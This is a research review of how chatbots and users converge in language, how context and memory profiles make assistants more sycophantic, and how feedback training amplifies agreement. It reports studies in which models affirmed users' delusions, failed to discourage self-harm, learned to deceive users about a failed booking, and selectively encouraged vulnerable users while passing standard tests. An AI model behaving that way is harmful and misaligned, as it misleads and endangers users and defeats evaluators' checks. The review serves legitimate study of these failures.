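The users' scores may also overstate ChatGPT's influence on them. If someone asks about a budget, reads the reply and asks another question about the budget, the second question counts as convergence towards ChatGPT, even though the user may only have been continuing with their own subject.

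Blevins also checked whether convergence rose or fell as conversations went on. Ten of the 32 trends were statistically significant, four upward and six downward. On function words, users and ChatGPT both converged more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese, while the English and Ubuntu scores were flat. There was no sign that either side generally became more responsive.

The convergence score can stay steady while the parties grow more similar, as Blevins points out. In the two-variable model with a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the gap between the parties halves at every step while the coupling stays constant. The convergence score is more like the coupling than the gap. If a user picks up one word from each reply and keeps using it, the shared vocabulary grows while the rate of borrowing stays the same. The score can be much the same if the user drops each word after one use, but then there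 is no lasting similarity.

The study covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have replaced, and conversations of two to ten exchanges. Because both human comparisons are in English, it can't show whether users in the other seven languages treated ChatGPT as they would a person. WildChat is also an unusual sample. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat heavily overrepresents highly proficient users and includes many automated requests that weren't really conversations.

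Other models adapt to their partners too. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models write replies within existing dialogues between people. The models often matched the previous speaker's wording and message length more closely than the original human reply did. Models with additional training to follow instructions generally matched the speaker less closely than models without it. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) had two GPT-4o agents with different assigned styles talk to each other, and the agents' sentence structures grew steadily more alike.

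### Do users change as the conversation goes on?

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, looked for accumulated similarity in 1,319 English conversations between WildChat users and GPT-4o. They compared each user message with the GPT-4o reply just before it and with a random one from another conversation. If users adapt, their messages should resemble their own assistant's reply more than the random one. They made the same comparison for GPT-4o's replies. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, using the rates of ten kinds of function words.

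GPT-4o adapted from its first reply, which was 0.171 more similar to its own user's message than to a random user's. This advantage fell to about 0.068 and stayed there over the next ten replies. The corresponding advantage for users was smaller, averaging 0.037, but it grew by about 0.004 per turn. This growth was reliable for only two kinds of words, first-person singular pronouns ("I", "my") and second-person pronouns ("you"). The growth was strongest in open-ended conversations and absent in those about coding.

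The effect is small. Similarity between user and assistant rose over time in only 50.2% of conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest that users were moving towards GPT-4o's habit of rarely using "I". But people in recorded telephone calls also said "I" less as they went on, so this may happen in any conversation. Users were also more similar to the replies they received than to GPT-4o's replies to other people, and this gap grew over time. A drift towards GPT-4o's usual style wouldn't widen the gap, because it would make users more similar to both sets of replies. The widening suggests something particular to each conversation, perhaps role-play in which both sides start writing as "I" and "you".

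These findings are compatible with those of Blevins, who measured how strongly each message responded to the one before it. They add some evidence that users change gradually, though only in one language and for two kinds of pronouns.

Neither study could vary the assistant's style, because both used existing conversations. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 312 people to a friendly chatbot or a direct one. Each person had up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a city map with the chatbot's help. The friendly chatbot wrote longer messages with more positive words, but its users wrote messages about as long as the other group's and showed no clear increase in positive words. Neither group's style moved measurably towards its chatbot's. But the friendly chatbot's users were more satisfied with the conversation, and 76% of them found the embassy, against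 62% with the direct version.

Derner and colleagues found that some categories of words, especially numbers and work-related terms, tended to be frequent on both sides of the same conversation. That doesn't show who influenced whom, since a user who asks how many streets to walk will get a number back. The random assignment is the better test, and it gives little support to the idea that people copy a chatbot's general manner, at least in a short task with a clear goal.

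### Do the assistant's words stay with people?

Particular words seem to spread more easily than tone. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", the chatbot used for various things. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

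This is good evidence that people can keep using an assistant's words after a conversation ends, though only over a few minutes. It also suggests why the embassy experiment found so little. A label for an object is easy to borrow and helps people be understood, but someone asking for directions has no particular need to sound cheerful.

To study longer-term effects, Yakura and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026, keeping only conversations that seemed unscripted, because a speaker might have used ChatGPT to write a script. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. It was only 9% higher in a sample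 covering all subjects, and slightly lower in sports podcasts.

The increase in "delve" didn't last. By the final six months of the data, its use was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then "delve" was well known as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it, which would fit accommodation theory's prediction that people diverge when they want to keep their distance. Other favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

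A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found more mixed results. It compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Overall use of 20 words associated with AI rose by roughly a quarter, while synonyms such as "explore" showed no overall change. But six of the 20 words became less common, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. Nearly a third of the later material came from the Lex Fridman podcast, so a few speakers could have strongly influenced the result.

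Changes in writing are harder to interpret, because some of the text may have come directly from a model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which essays by people who relied heavily on AI were similar to one another and different from those people wrote alone. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice. Essays by people who only asked for advice or information stayed closer to the unaided ones. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Style changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than between any other two successive three-year periods. Yet the changes from year to year were among the smallest on record. This pattern fits a long trend, to which language models may have contributed, better than it fits a sudden break.

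None of these collections of podcasts and papers shows how an individual's language changes as they use an assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson come closer, having studied up to six months of conversations from about 12,000 Bing Copilot users. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length. The change across the whole population was about three times as large, mainly because new users wrote differently from earlier ones. Sentence length is a crude measure and could miss borrowed words. Still, the result shows how a population's language can change a good deal while most people in it keep their habits.

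### Shared words and shared beliefs

Similar language is weak evidence of similar opinions. An assistant that corrects someone who thinks her tablets are safe with alcohol will probably repeat "tablets" and "alcohol", so it would score highly on noun convergence while contradicting her. Negation is just as ambiguous. If a user writes "I'm not overreacting", the assistant could agree by replying "No, you're not" or express doubt by replying "I'm not so sure", and both replies contain a negation.

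Some words, however, carry a judgement. If the teacher writes that her colleague "dumps" the photocopying on her, and the assistant offers advice about the "dumping", it has accepted her description without examining it. This is close to one of Brennan's conceptual pacts, but the choice of word matters more here than it does in naming a fish. Average scores for pronouns and common nouns can't detect this, so researchers would have to pick out the loaded descriptions and check whether the assistant endorses, questions or merely quotes them.

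In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions that develop during long use of chatbots, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) also distinguish linguistic alignment from sycophancy. They suspect the two may reinforce each other, but say researchers have yet to study whether closer alignment makes delusions more likely. Beliefs can also converge without similar wording. A user who accepts an assistant's claim may repeat it to a friend in their own words, and a convergence score would not detect the shared belief.

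## Why does an assistant drift toward its user during long use?

Over a long conversation, an assistant's replies can come to reflect its user's opinions, mood or self-image more than they did at the start. The weights don't change, so the cause must be in the context. The schoolteacher's assistant could be inferring her views from things she mentions in passing, responding to views she states outright, or continuing the sympathy in its own earlier replies. A memory profile could also bring her grievance into a conversation she thinks is a fresh start. In ordinary use these effects occur together, so the most informative experiments add or remove one part of the context at a time.

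### Inferring views the user hasn't stated

To be useful, assistants have to infer what users mean but don't say. Yao gives the example of a programmer who writes that an error has taken up three hours. A good reply treats this statement as a request for help. Models can infer character in much the same way. Jain and colleagues cite research by Peters and Matz in which language models inferred people's personality traits from conversations of only 15 turns.

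Once a model has inferred someone's politics, it can slant an explanation to suit them. Jain and colleagues tested for this behavior, called perspective sycophancy, with the 38 students from their two-week study. They had either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini describe one possible policy on each of ten topics in US politics, such as taxes and immigration, once with the student's whole conversation in the context and once without it. Students rated how closely each version matched their own views, from 1 to 4. They also judged the models' guesses about their politics. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students and GPT's for 71%.

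The conversation alone made no reliable difference to the ratings, with estimated changes of +0.18 points for Claude (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT (p = 0.78). Ratings were higher when the model had understood the student. A very accurate guess was associated with ratings about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT than when the model declined to guess.

The likely reason is that a model needs some idea of a person's politics to tilt an explanation of tax policy toward them. Two weeks of questions about statistics homework and recipes may not provide that. But students weren't randomly assigned to have views that were easy or hard to infer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, students with strong party loyalties could be easier to please as well as having views that are easier to infer.

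### Responding to what the user says they believe

When a user states a belief, the model doesn't have to infer it. Jain and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models agreed more often when users put their opinion in the original question than when they disputed the answer afterwards. Models also agreed more with a belief stated in the first person than with the same belief stated in the third person. By that pattern, the teacher would get more agreement for "I think he does it on purpose" than for "my sister thinks he does it on purpose".

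Assistants also agree more with users who seem closed to disagreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The researchers tested these messages on 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted "inappropriate agreement", meaning replies that endorsed a claim when they should have corrected or qualified it. With no conversation history, the average rate was 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when the user seemed closed to it.

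Repeating a claim has a less regular effect. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which seven models were repeatedly given the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the statement rather than drifting steadily toward the user. Geometry is also an easy case because the model has learned the right answer from many sources. It has no such knowledge of a user's own circumstances, such as why a particular teacher leaves the photocopying to someone else.

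### Continuing its own earlier agreement

A model can recognise a delusional claim and still endorse it in conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with simulated users and three models: Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a version of Qwen. When Luthra separately presented a model with claims it had affirmed in conversation, the model criticised them correctly, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

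Luthra then tried to correct the models mid-conversation by telling them to be honest, telling them that their engagement had made the user more confident, or having them assess their own behaviour. Each intervention led the models to push back explicitly. But once the simulated user returned to the original theme, the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

Luthra's preferred explanation is self-consistency. By the time the correction arrives, the context holds many replies that validate the user and only one that doesn't, so the next reply is likely to resemble the majority. Luthra hasn't tested this, and the experiments can't separate it from a simpler explanation, that the assistant is swayed by what the user has written. Presenting a claim on its own removes both the assistant's earlier replies and everything the user has written in support of the claim. A cleaner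 test would keep the user's messages and rewrite only the assistant's replies.

The samples were also small, and Luthra ran most of the interventions on Haiku 5.5 alone. Telling the model that the user held a senior position had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content from the messages, but the same limits apply to these results.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check using 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed each stretch to newer models up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. They then moved on to the user's next message, always using the original transcript as the history. GPT-4o had written most of the assistant's lines in these transcripts, so a model such as GPT-5.4 had to continue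 from agreement it hadn't written.

GPT-5.4 mostly didn't follow the old pattern, showing delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of its replies. GPT-4o scored 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same material. That is a fairer baseline than the original chatbots' 86.2%, because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Newer models were not always better, though. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, was more likely than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to express a relationship with the user, for example by declaring romantic feelings (27.0% against 13.6%).

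Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When the context included 350 more of the preceding messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After adjusting for how often the assistant had already shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6. This suggests that a model's tendency to repeat the assistant's earlier behaviour only partly explains the increase. Length had no detectable effect on their measure of sycophancy, which included flattery and attributing great significance to the user's ideas.

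Self-consistency should preserve disagreement as well as agreement. If an assistant questions a strange claim in its second reply, its third reply continues from a sceptical message. This could help to explain a result from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how conversation history affects replies to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety, including Claude and the newest GPT model tested, became more cautious as the chats went on. Grok and Gemini did worst. An assistant's first few replies may therefore strongly affect how it behaves much later. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbots' influence on their own later messages was strong and stable.

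### What a memory profile carries over

To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues used ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student might have sent them, and ended each with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the replies and matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

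Five models answered the questions without context, with a participant's two-week conversation, and with a memory profile the researchers extracted from that conversation. The table gives each model's rate of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated percentage-point change from each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
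| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Agreement, unlike political slant, didn't depend on how well the model understood the student, since a model can tell someone they did nothing wrong without knowing who they are. Neither the accuracy of the model's guess about the student's personality nor the student's gender or politics made a significant difference.

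The profiles contained less information than the conversations they came from, yet in three models they had a much larger effect. This may be because the memory condition included an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Commercial assistants may use different wording, which their makers don't publish, so the size of the effect in ordinary products is unknown.

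The position of user information in the context may matter as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When the researchers put 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points. A profile may therefore have most influence at the start of a new chat, when the context contains little else.

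A third explanation concerns what memory systems leave out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated short conversations in which a user voiced a misconception about science, medicine or right and wrong. They then asked a model a question to which the misconception suggested a wrong answer. In some tests the model could read the whole conversation. In others it received only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from the conversation. They counted how often a model switched to the wrong answer when it had answered correctly without any context.

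GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 18.1% with Zep's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on the science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. A model may be less sure of its own answers to moral questions. It may also take a note about the user's principles as a request to apply them, in which case some of these switches would be mistaken attempts to accommodate the user.

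Suppose the assistant tells the woman who believes her tablets are safe with alcohol that she is wrong, and she isn't convinced. A system that extracts facts mainly from users' messages may store "believes her tablets are safe with alcohol" in its notes and omit the objection, so the model sees only her belief in the next conversation. Bensal and colleagues found this pattern with Mem0, where the switch rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's moral misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep's notes retained more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had been critical.

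When the simulated user accepted the correction, Mem0 did pass on the change of mind, and its rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate beliefs were also passed on, and led models to correct their answers to between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. Bensal and colleagues also separately varied the content of the notes and the wording that introduced them. Both increased sycophancy, the content more than the wording, so Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions is only partly right.

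These conversations had at most four turns on each side, so the study can't show how notes build up over months. It does show that recent models, including GPT-5.2, are vulnerable. GPT-5.1 had shown no significant change in Jain and colleagues' advice test, though, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to whether a model is safe with memory.

### Keeping up with a change of mind

An assistant that never updated its picture of the user would be irritating and sometimes harmful. If a woman who drinks alcohol while taking tablets reads the leaflet and stops drinking, the assistant should stop assuming that she mixes the two. The difficulty is following a user's real changes of mind without inventing or encouraging other changes.

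*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from 2,400 simulated user histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. Annotators wrote 40% of the histories and a language model generated the rest. In some sessions, the user saw new evidence and changed their view. In others, the user faced pressure but no evidence. After each session, a model had to estimate the user's current beliefs on a scale from −1 to +1.

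One of the scores, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is the share of evidence sessions in which the model substantially revised its estimate, minus the share of no-evidence sessions in which it did. A model that revised in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of no-evidence sessions would score 0.5. With access to the five most relevant earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. However, GPT-4o was better at estimating users' views after they had really changed their minds, scoring 0.83 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

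Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following the user and resisting drift, and that access to past sessions helps only with following the user. The second claim is doubtful because it relies on a drift score that compares the direction of the model's revision with the direction of the user's actual change, in sessions where the user wasn't supposed to change. With almost no actual change to compare against, the score is hard to interpret. All seven models improved on the Evidence Sensitivity Index, which doesn't have this problem, when they could see earlier sessions.

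The benchmark also measures a model's estimate of the user's beliefs, whereas sycophancy concerns what the model tells the user. An assistant could accurately track how bitter the teacher has become and still suggest that she talk to her colleague before she complains. Accurate tracking may help, since an assistant can't detect that someone's views are hardening without some record of their earlier views.

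### Context that comes from no user

As a control, Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated conversations matched in length to the students' own. These came from Ultrachat, a collection of machine-generated exchanges about factual questions and writing tasks, and none described a user. Agreement sycophancy still rose by 5 percentage points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, this was close to the effect of the students' real conversations.

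Some of the agreement people see after long use may therefore have nothing to do with them. A long context may make some models worse at judging a situation, and the study's scoring would count a vague reply that failed to mention any fault as sycophantic. Llama is the most likely example, because it produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic contexts. The researchers excluded the gibberish, but Llama's remaining replies may have suffered in less obvious ways. A history of fulfilled requests may also encourage a model to keep being obliging.

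Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the opposite with their own control, a 32,000-token conversation about maths, science and coding, which lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points on average. Length alone is evidently not enough to make every model more agreeable. The two studies used different models and questions, either of which could explain the disagreement. The content of the filler may also matter, since technical questions have right and wrong answers, while writing tasks mostly call for doing as the user asks.

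### Drift in other directions

An assistant can change a great deal during a conversation without moving toward the user. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far models depart from the helpful character that their training gives them. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like its current character is.

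Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their usual character. Emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted steadily and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by keeping the model's activations within a normal range along the axis. That is good evidence that the drift contributed to the harm, at least in these three fairly old models.

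The axis measures distance from the default character, not closeness to the user. When the researchers pushed models far along it, the replies often became mystical and theatrical. If an accountant confides in an assistant and it starts replying with prophecies, the accountant has influenced the assistant, but the two haven't become more alike. In this report's terms, there is coupling from user to assistant without convergence.

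Structured use may avoid much of this drift. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 80 older adults a spoken assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant received a profile of each person and summaries of earlier sessions. Each session had a set goal and required steps, such as recalling and reflecting on a memory. Over 473 sessions, the assistant made only modest use of personal details, and it left out required steps more often than it wandered off the plan. Three days is a short trial, but the assistant had the kind of stored context that caused problems in other studies.

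Models also drift in conversations without a human. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward a characteristic style that varied little by topic. This is an attractor state, a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The patterns reappeared when the researchers repeated some of the debates and when they removed the instruction to take sides. Anthropic reported an extreme case in 2025. In at least 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages made largely of symbols.

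When different models debated each other, each tended to move toward its partner's usual endpoint, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku changed little and drew other models toward its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. How far an assistant adapts to a human user probably also varies by model.

A small change to the two-variable model shows how to tell the two kinds of drift apart. Let the assistant have a tendency of its own, c, which pushes its replies in one direction whoever the user is. If the user's level x stays fixed, the assistant's level follows

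y(t+1) = a y(t) + b x + c

and settles at (bx + c)/(1 − a). Take a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and c = 1.5, again only as an illustration. With a user at +10, the assistant settles at 11.7, and it looks as though it has adopted the user's view and gone further. With a user at −10, it settles at −1.7. The midpoint of the two results, 5, is the model's own drift, and the 6.7 on either side of it is the user's influence. A researcher who studied only the first user would attribute all of it to the user.

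Comparing different users, or giving a model the wrong user's history, is therefore a better test than watching one conversation grow more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models somebody else's profile and found little effect on agreement, so the 7-point increase came from information that fitted the user. A long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, and some increase appeared even when the conversation had been with a different person. Talking about personal matters seems to make models somewhat more agreeable to whoever writes next.

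## Does user approval shape later versions of the assistant?

When the schoolteacher presses the thumbs-up button under a sympathetic reply, the model she is using does not change. But if the company trains on such ratings, they can affect the next version, which she and everyone else will then use. This slower feedback loop changes the model's weights rather than its context.

User approval begins to shape later versions of the assistant when people choose between two replies to the same message or rate a single reply. The company uses these judgements to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts them and can score any reply. The company then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People use the new assistant, perhaps get used to its manner, and rate its replies in turn. Approval would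 still shape the assistant if using it never changed people's ratings, but the influence would run only one way.

### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this kind of training makes an assistant more agreeable. An invented example illustrates the main result. Suppose people complain to an assistant about their colleagues. The assistant takes the user's side in 20% of its replies, and in the rest it suggests that the colleague may see things differently. When raters compare one reply of each kind, they choose the agreeable one 55% of the time.

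A standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 55% preference therefore gives the agreeable reply a score lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training raises the expected score but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, this multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by (0.55/0.45)^β. The table also shows the case where raters choose agreement only 45% of the time.

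| Optimisation strength β | Agreeable replies, raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Agreeable replies, raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

Raters who are almost indifferent can thus produce an assistant that nearly always agrees or almost never does. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it endorsed a claim only once in a thousand replies, as it might with an obvious falsehood, a β of 10 would raise the rate to just 0.7%. Real scores also vary among replies of the same kind, so under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring agreeable replies can increase agreement even when agreeable replies score lower on average.

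Suppose the company trains with β = 5 in each round and starts from the previous round's model. The first round raises agreement from 20% to 41%. If raters' preferences stay the same, the second raises it to 65%. If people have come to expect sympathy and now choose it 60% of the time, the second round raises agreement to 84%. If they have tired of sympathy and choose it 45% of the time, agreement falls back to 20%. A company that returned to the original model for each round would keep the increases from accumulating, but any change in people's ratings would still affect the result.

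### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favoured replies that matched the user's views, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between replies. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

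Sharma and colleagues found that optimising replies against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the selected replies repeated fewer of users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that earlier training probably contributed.

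Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

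In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta published a study that traces sycophancy through preference data, automated judges and personalisation. For the preference data, they graded how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of human choices, including HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
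| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and find that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery. Its small size is less reassuring, because people chose the more agreeable reply in about 59% of pairs without ties in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with 55% in the invented example. Whether that does harm depends on which replies people choose when the user is wrong, and those results differ between datasets. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they chose the less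 agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. The study didn't train a model on these choices, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

Who rates the replies may explain some of the disagreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, because that person shares any misconception in it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is a particularly risky source of training data.

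### Training on simulated users

Companies have mostly relied on paid raters, but users' ratings are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the risks of using them by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some simulated users described a destructive urge to a chatbot therapist and rated it highly when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence and drug use. In another setting, the assistant's booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

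Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task, the model trained on filtered data mostly stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

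The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward them. But it shows that a small group's ratings can affect how a model treats that group without changing the model's average behaviour much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

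The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its first account, the company admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

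Before launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response. User approval was therefore both a training signal and a reason to launch, so the user trial was a poor check on any bias in the ratings used in training.

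This is the clearest known case of user approval contributing to sycophancy in a widely used assistant. But OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The episode also lasted only days, which was too short for users to adapt to the new model and then train its successor with their ratings. User feedback also helped end the episode, since OpenAI lists that feedback among the signals that revealed the problem.

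*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with ratings in another chat product. Users often didn't give a thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question, and tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings learned these patterns. The developers decided against optimising for its predictions directly, but still used them as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

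### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

Two recent studies challenge the view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Both use open models whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference training usually follows.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such model families. The table shows their results averaged across the families.

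| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase, in the advice test, came with the example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences.

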